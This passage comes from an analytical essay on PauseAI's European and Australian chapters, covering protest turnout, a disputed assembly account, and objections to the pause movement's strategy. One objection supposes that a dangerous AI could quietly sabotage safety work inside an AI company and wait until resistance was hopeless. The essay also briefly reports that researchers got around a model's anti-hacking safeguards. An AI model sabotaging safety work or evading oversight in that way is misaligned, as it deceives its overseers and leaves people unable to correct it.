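London also draws larger crowds. On 28 February 2026, the British chapter and a new group called Pull the Plug marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an assembly after the march. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 in its press release, which is consistent with both figures. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer for the climate group recalled marching with thousands of others, far more than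 the other sources reported.

The press figures for 21 November are further apart, at hundreds and around 1,000, and Mills doesn't say who counted the 1,000. *Vers l'IA-pocalypse?* (2026), an interview with a PauseAI member published by the Swiss anti-capitalist movement solidaritéS, includes a photo of the demonstration, but one photo isn't enough to establish the number. Turnout can safely be put at several hundred and may have reached 1,000.

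If the estimate of 1,000 is right, London's march was about eleven times as large as the Berlin rally three weeks earlier. London has more than twice as many inhabitants as Berlin, so its turnout per inhabitant was four or five times as high. This may be partly because London has more groups to draw on. Pull the Plug helped bring people to the February march, and on 5 December it and Extinction Rebellion brought out hundreds more for a protest partly about the energy use of data centres.

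The growth since February may also owe more to the news than to organising. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days in September, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. PauseAI had been preparing for this kind of surge, so its organisers deserve some credit for being ready to receive the newcomers, but not for the news stories that prompted them to sign up. If at least 20,000 people signed up, at most one in twenty of them can have marched in November.

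PauseAI's attendance counts are more reliable than its explanations of what happened at its events. Da Rui and Fournes write that, at the assembly after the February march, people who had come because of AI's present harms converged on the demand for a pause of their own accord. That would matter because it would mean a PauseAI event can turn general unease about AI into support for the group's main demand.

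A participant contradicted this in the comments. By this participant's account, people sat at tables of about eight and shared their concerns. One person from each table summarised them, and somebody combined the summaries into a longer list. Extinction appeared on several lists because some people already believed in the risk when they arrived. The discussions produced no agreement, and as far as the participant could tell, nobody changed their mind. The groups behind the march had agreed on the demand for a pause beforehand.

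The participant is more convincing, because they described the procedure in detail and, as someone considering a donation, had no obvious reason to belittle PauseAI. Transformer also describes an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups and the organisers welcomed disagreement, and it reports no common conclusion. It quotes Fournes telling the crowd outside Google DeepMind, "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down," but he said this during the march, before the assembly had begun.

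Da Rui and Fournes probably reported the convergence in good faith. Organisers who have worked for months on a demand will easily hear agreement among worried people, and the participant suspected a misunderstanding. But the claim that the Brussels conference led Benifei to his suggestion comes from the same text and rests on the same kind of impression, so it needs confirmation from Benifei or someone else who was there.

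## Objections from within the AI safety community

PauseAI's case for its chapters rests on four premises:

1. Politicians who privately agree about the risk won't act until organised voters want them to.
2. Pressure in countries such as France and Germany matters, although companies build frontier AI in the United States and China.
3. The movement will keep to existential risk as it grows.
4. The PauseAI name helps.

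People who take existential risk seriously have disputed all of them, mostly in comments on da Rui and Fournes's June appeal and in older forum threads.

### Whether politicians need organised voters

The best counterexample is what commenters call the Fable ban. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against its use for hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

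On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities in the demonstration minor and said other public models could find them too.

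Voters played no visible part in this, so a commenter from the French centre CeSIA doubted that policymakers need strong incentives from the public. The commenter thought that people in the AI safety community with White House contacts have much more leverage than a movement.

Fournes conceded that policymakers sometimes act without a constituency, but he claimed that they won't agree to a binding, lasting and international pause without one, because it would hurt a powerful industry and governments that want to lead in AI. He also conceded that influence at the top is more effective, but argued that industry has already spent far more money there, while few people are working on ordinary legislators and voters. He added that another executive can undo an overnight decision just as quickly.

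Officials revoked the ban on 30 June, only eighteen days after it began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The ban therefore looks more like it ended through negotiation than because no voters defended it.

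Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge another counterexample, the moratorium on human cloning, which governments agreed to without a strong constituency behind it. They argue that the incentives to continue are much stronger in AI. That seems right, since no one was close to earning billions from human cloning.

The CeSIA commenter also suggested that a good survey might do some of what a movement does by showing legislators and candidates that the public supports them. On this point, Da Rui and Fournes rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A survey shows numbers but hardly any commitment, because answering a question takes little effort. A politician can reasonably suspect that most respondents will have forgotten about AI by election day.

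In a 2025 forum discussion, a critic raised a different objection, that PauseAI counts on alarming events to bring people onto the streets, but a dangerous AI system might avoid alarming anyone. It could quietly sabotage safety work inside an AI company and wait until resistance was hopeless. September's surge of British sign-ups is a partial answer, since it happened without a catastrophe, but it still depended on behaviour that people could detect.

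The premise is false as a general rule about governments but plausible for a treaty. There is little direct evidence for it. Saskia Bricmont, the MEP who asked PauseAI for more public support, may have meant what she said, or she may have been politely declining.

### What research finds about protest

Even if politicians need organised voters, protests may not produce them. The *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, finds moderate evidence that protests affect public opinion, public debate and voting, with shifts of roughly 2 to 5 per cent in natural experiments. The evidence on policy is more mixed, and the effect seems to depend heavily on political structures and existing public opinion.

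A critic in the discussion under *Protest movements*, a forum post about Social Change Lab's research, thought that the standard of evidence was too low. If researchers ran a thousand studies of something useless, about fifty would find a statistically significant effect by chance, and a reviewer who collected only those fifty would seem to have strong evidence. The critic also objected that poll respondents may say what they think the pollster wants to hear, and that the post wasn't about the median protest but didn't say clearly which protests it was about. This last point matters for PauseAI, whose protests outside London may well be below the median.

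*Do protests work?*, another forum review, is stricter. Its author, who disclosed a conflict of interest involving a donation in 2024, excluded laboratory experiments. The author also excluded ordinary correlations, since protests may simply happen where people already support the cause. Most of the remaining studies are natural experiments that use rain. Rain on the day of a protest keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so researchers can compare places where it rained with places that stayed dry. Five studies qualified, but one, on Black Lives Matter, was left out of the main analysis because it failed a check for spurious effects. The other four consistently found that nonviolent protests in the United States raised support for the cause or the vote share of the party closer to it.

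This is fairly good evidence that large American protests can shift votes, but much weaker evidence about a protest of ninety people at the Brandenburg Gate. Even if a rally convinces a German voter that a pause is needed, that voter may find no major party that supports one.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of an AI protest in this way. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of Social Change Lab described protests about AI as scattered and local. The article credits activists with winning bans on facial recognition in cities like San Francisco after police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams. But the San Francisco example is wrong, because the city passed its ban in 2019, before the arrest in January 2020.

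### Influence from outside the United States and China

One commenter under the June appeal thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated because PauseAI doesn't operate in either of the two countries that matter most. A founding director of PauseAI Australia replied that every country has some influence on others. Australia, for instance, gets on relatively well with the United States and trades a great deal with China. The director had first put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15 per cent and had since raised that estimate, though it was still far below 50.

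The commenter agreed about the influence and asked how much less effective it was to work in a less influential country. They guessed that a treaty is three times as likely to go through if it originates with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but said they had no evidence for the number and didn't know where to find any.

The guess only compares what happens after policymakers are convinced. A donor also needs to know how hard it is to convince them. If $50,000 has a 1 per cent chance of persuading American policymakers to seek a treaty, and they would then have a 30 per cent chance of getting one, the donation raises the chance of a treaty by 0.3 percentage points. The ratio of three implies that Australian policymakers would have a 10 per cent chance, so the same money would do equally well in Australia if it had a 3 per cent chance of persuading them.

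That could easily be true. In the United States, advocates face opponents such as Leading the Future, a network of political funds that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Australian politicians seem to hear about AI risk from hardly anyone, so a ratio of three is no reason for a donor to avoid Australia.

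But a ratio of three seems too low. If American policymakers want a treaty, one of the two essential signatories already supports it, whereas Australia would still have to persuade both. With a ratio of thirty, the $50,000 would need a 30 per cent chance of winning over the Australian government to be as effective, which is absurdly high.

France and Germany probably fall in between. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a treaty needs a government with enough standing to convene the negotiations, as Britain convened the AI summit at Bletchley Park. France has since hosted both an AI summit and the G7, so it could plausibly do this. German and Dutch companies also make equipment that the most advanced chip factories need, which gives European governments bargaining power.

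Another Australian volunteer argued that non-aligned countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore could offer Washington and Beijing a way out that neither would see as a surrender. This is a good argument for the chapters PauseAI would like to start in Asia, but it applies less well to France and Germany because both are American allies.

The ratio of German to American influence hardly matters for volunteers. Katrin, the hypothetical tax clerk in Leipzig, can't spend her Tuesday evenings visiting a senator's office in Ohio. She can give her five hours a week to the German chapter or to something else in Germany, and Germany's smaller influence is a reason to stay at home only if it is close to zero. She could also send money to American advocates without giving up her evenings.

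A critic in 2025 doubted that this pressure could produce a workable treaty. A treaty would need the Trump administration to help stop a technology that the critic saw as America's only clear economic lead. Even then, a pause might just push AI research into secret military programmes, which the critic expected to take the lead within about three years. PauseAI proposes a treaty with inspections, but militaries tend to resist them. This objection is to a pause itself, so it applies equally wherever the chapters are based.

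### Keeping to existential risk

The founding director of the Australian chapter estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other AI harms or grievances. He said the chapter keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction and steers conversations about data centres back to it.

Other chapters may be less strict. The participant who disputed PauseAI's account of the London assembly in February also complained that a PauseAI representative did not mention extinction in a speech during the march. The participant had noticed the same omission in British campaigns to contact MPs, but acknowledged that PauseAI's core documents refer to an existential or civilisation-scale threat.

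Organisers who want high attendance are tempted to talk about jobs, as PauseAI's second joint campaign did, and to leave extinction out. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100.

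However, the trial measured people's reactions to reading material in a quiet month. The surge of British sign-ups came six months later, when warnings of extinction were all over the news. Starting with extinction may usually work poorly with strangers but work very well when the news is already covering it.

Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his organisation welcomes people with any concern about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. But a critic in an older forum thread argued that AI policies can differ in many ways, so a coalition of everyone who dislikes AI might end up restricting image generators, which have little to do with extinction. Such a coalition might even strengthen the largest companies by driving out independent researchers. Anton Leicht similarly predicted that a broad movement would confuse the debate with misguided proposals.

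Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, thinks many experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. She is probably right, but the worry applies even to people who understand the risks. A translator who joins a chapter because she is losing work to AI may fully understand extinction risk and still prefer a law that protects translators.

### Takeover and violence

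A commenter called TsviBT passed on a related worry from a group chat, warning that the chat was hostile to stopping AI research in general. The worry was that when amateurs gather a lot of political support, more skilful political actors soon take it over for their own ends. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from the railways, and which the railways are said to have used to suppress competition.

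Under a pause, AI companies might set up a sham self-regulation body, get it a seat on the panel that decides which research to allow, and secure an exception for "safety research". They would then block their competitors and carry on more or less as before. TsviBT did not think this likely or bad enough to outweigh the benefits of calling for a stop.

Another commenter replied that the railways took over an institution, so the example counts against any attempt at regulation, whether or not a popular movement asked for it. TsviBT answered that quiet negotiations are somewhat harder to hijack than a public movement. This may be true, but the companies are also much more likely to take part in them.

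PauseAI relies on one clear demand, on common rules that bind every chapter through the charter and the brand licence, and on members who notice when something is wrong. An Australian director described how a volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, which he took to a meeting of the national chapters. Within minutes, a representative with experience in climate campaigning warned that companies could use such guidelines as cover, and gave examples of greenwashing.

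That is encouraging, but a takeover would probably happen through a treaty's definitions and exceptions, which PauseAI mostly leaves to policy organisations. Those are easier to twist than the slogan "Pause AI". If the exceptions were bad enough, PauseAI's chapters would have to be willing to oppose a treaty with "pause" in its title, which would be hard after years of campaigning for one.

Violence could do more damage more quickly. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat it attributed to an activist, reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Transformer reported that Stop AI and PauseAI both responded by condemning violence. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, and da Rui and Fournes promise to dissociate publicly from anyone who advocates violence and not to ally with them. They think the damage would be reversible if PauseAI reacted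 quickly but catastrophic if it didn't.

These rules determine whom PauseAI marches with, but they don't control which groups newspapers cover together. Klute (2026), in *In der Anti-KI-Bewegung*, reported on left-wing protest against AI for the Berlin daily taz, under a headline phrased as a request to a chatbot for instructions on setting fire to a data centre. Someone who reads that headline and later sees a PauseAI stall may associate the two without asking about PauseAI's code of conduct.

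Disruption short of violence is a harder case. Rogers told Transformer that radical groups can draw attention to an issue and help moderate ones. He gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but made home insulation a prominent issue. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* used YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people, conducted three times around a wave of protests in Britain, and found that the disruption did not reduce public support for the cause. Other researchers found in three experiments that extreme tactics, including blocking traffic and damaging property, reduced support. Given this disagreement, PauseAI's ban on illegal tactics is sensible, particularly for small chapters that would struggle to recover from a week of bad press.

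On the whole, the premise that PauseAI will keep to existential risk is the most doubtful of the four. Its written positions keep to it, but half of its recruits care more about something else, and they will have more say as they become organisers. A chapter can also drift far from existential risk without contradicting the charter, by leaving the subject out of its speeches.

### Whether the name helps

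The CeSIA commenter eventually decided that PauseAI's main weakness might be its reputation. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had drawn far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Surveys also showed that many people wanted to slow AI down, but they didn't seem to want to associate with PauseAI.

Fournes blamed low reach. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, about 85 times what PauseAI spends in an average year. He also said that researchers such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect their position in the middle ground.

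Funding can explain why PauseAI collects fewer signatures from people who have never heard of it, but not why people who know it well keep away, including Bengio by Fournes's own account. This need not hurt the cause, because a minister may listen more readily to a scientist who has no ties to a protest movement. But PauseAI still loses some of its most useful potential supporters because of its name.

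Part of the reluctance to support PauseAI comes from concern about status. One researcher wrote in a forum thread that publicly supporting PauseAI felt silly, because protests seem low-status next to machine learning research or long policy reports, but supported PauseAI US anyway. Another critic accused PauseAI of juvenile stunts and of calling the heads of AI companies evil. When someone asked for evidence, the critic linked to a video of a protest and conceded that its chants were milder, saying that OpenAI "sucks" and that Demis Hassabis is "reckless". A defender pointed out that this is tame for a protest.

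Some critics object to the word "pause" itself. They think the AI safety community has little political capital and wastes it on a demand that makes politicians stop listening, when it could be asking companies to adopt better controls. An advocate of movement-building replied with the example of SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that mainly required safety plans and audits from developers of the largest models. AI companies fought it hard, and the governor vetoed it. The example suggests that modest demands can also meet strong opposition, though one bill doesn't show that they always fail.

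The most bitter argument is about PauseAI US. Dave Kasten, a commenter under the June appeal, wrote that its leader, Holly Elmore, had repeatedly attacked him on Twitter for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present, and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. He said she had also attacked Amanda Askell of Anthropic and people at ARI, a group that promotes AI safety in Congress. He saw this as more than a private matter because Elmore had written that her tweets represent the worldview of PauseAI US. Kasten still told some people that donating to PauseAI US made sense given their values, but he would not donate to it himself under Elmore, or to PauseAI while it kept the shared name and said so little about the two groups' common history.

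Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, defended Elmore. He argued that joining an AI company is morally wrong, especially for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity, and that people who do so otherwise hear only praise on Twitter. Another commenter, Caleb Biddulph, read Elmore's posts and found much in them appealing. He thought it useful for someone to confront people with the idea that they are complicit in something evil, but he wasn't sure her style was the best way to do it.

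This is a reasonable defence of harshly criticising people who build frontier AI, but it doesn't cover Kasten's complaint, which is largely about attacks on people who attended a conference or lobbied for safety laws. Insulting them makes cooperation harder and doesn't discourage anyone from working at an AI company.

PauseAI has since withdrawn its endorsement of Elmore's leadership. This meets Kasten's demand that it take a stand but doesn't address his objection to the name. Another commenter wrote that what either organisation does will reflect on both unless one changes its name. The reputational damage is probably worst among English-speaking AI safety professionals, who follow these quarrels and also advise donors. A member of the Bundestag is unlikely to have read about them, and the French chapter is less likely to be confused with the other organisation because it is called Pause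 IA.
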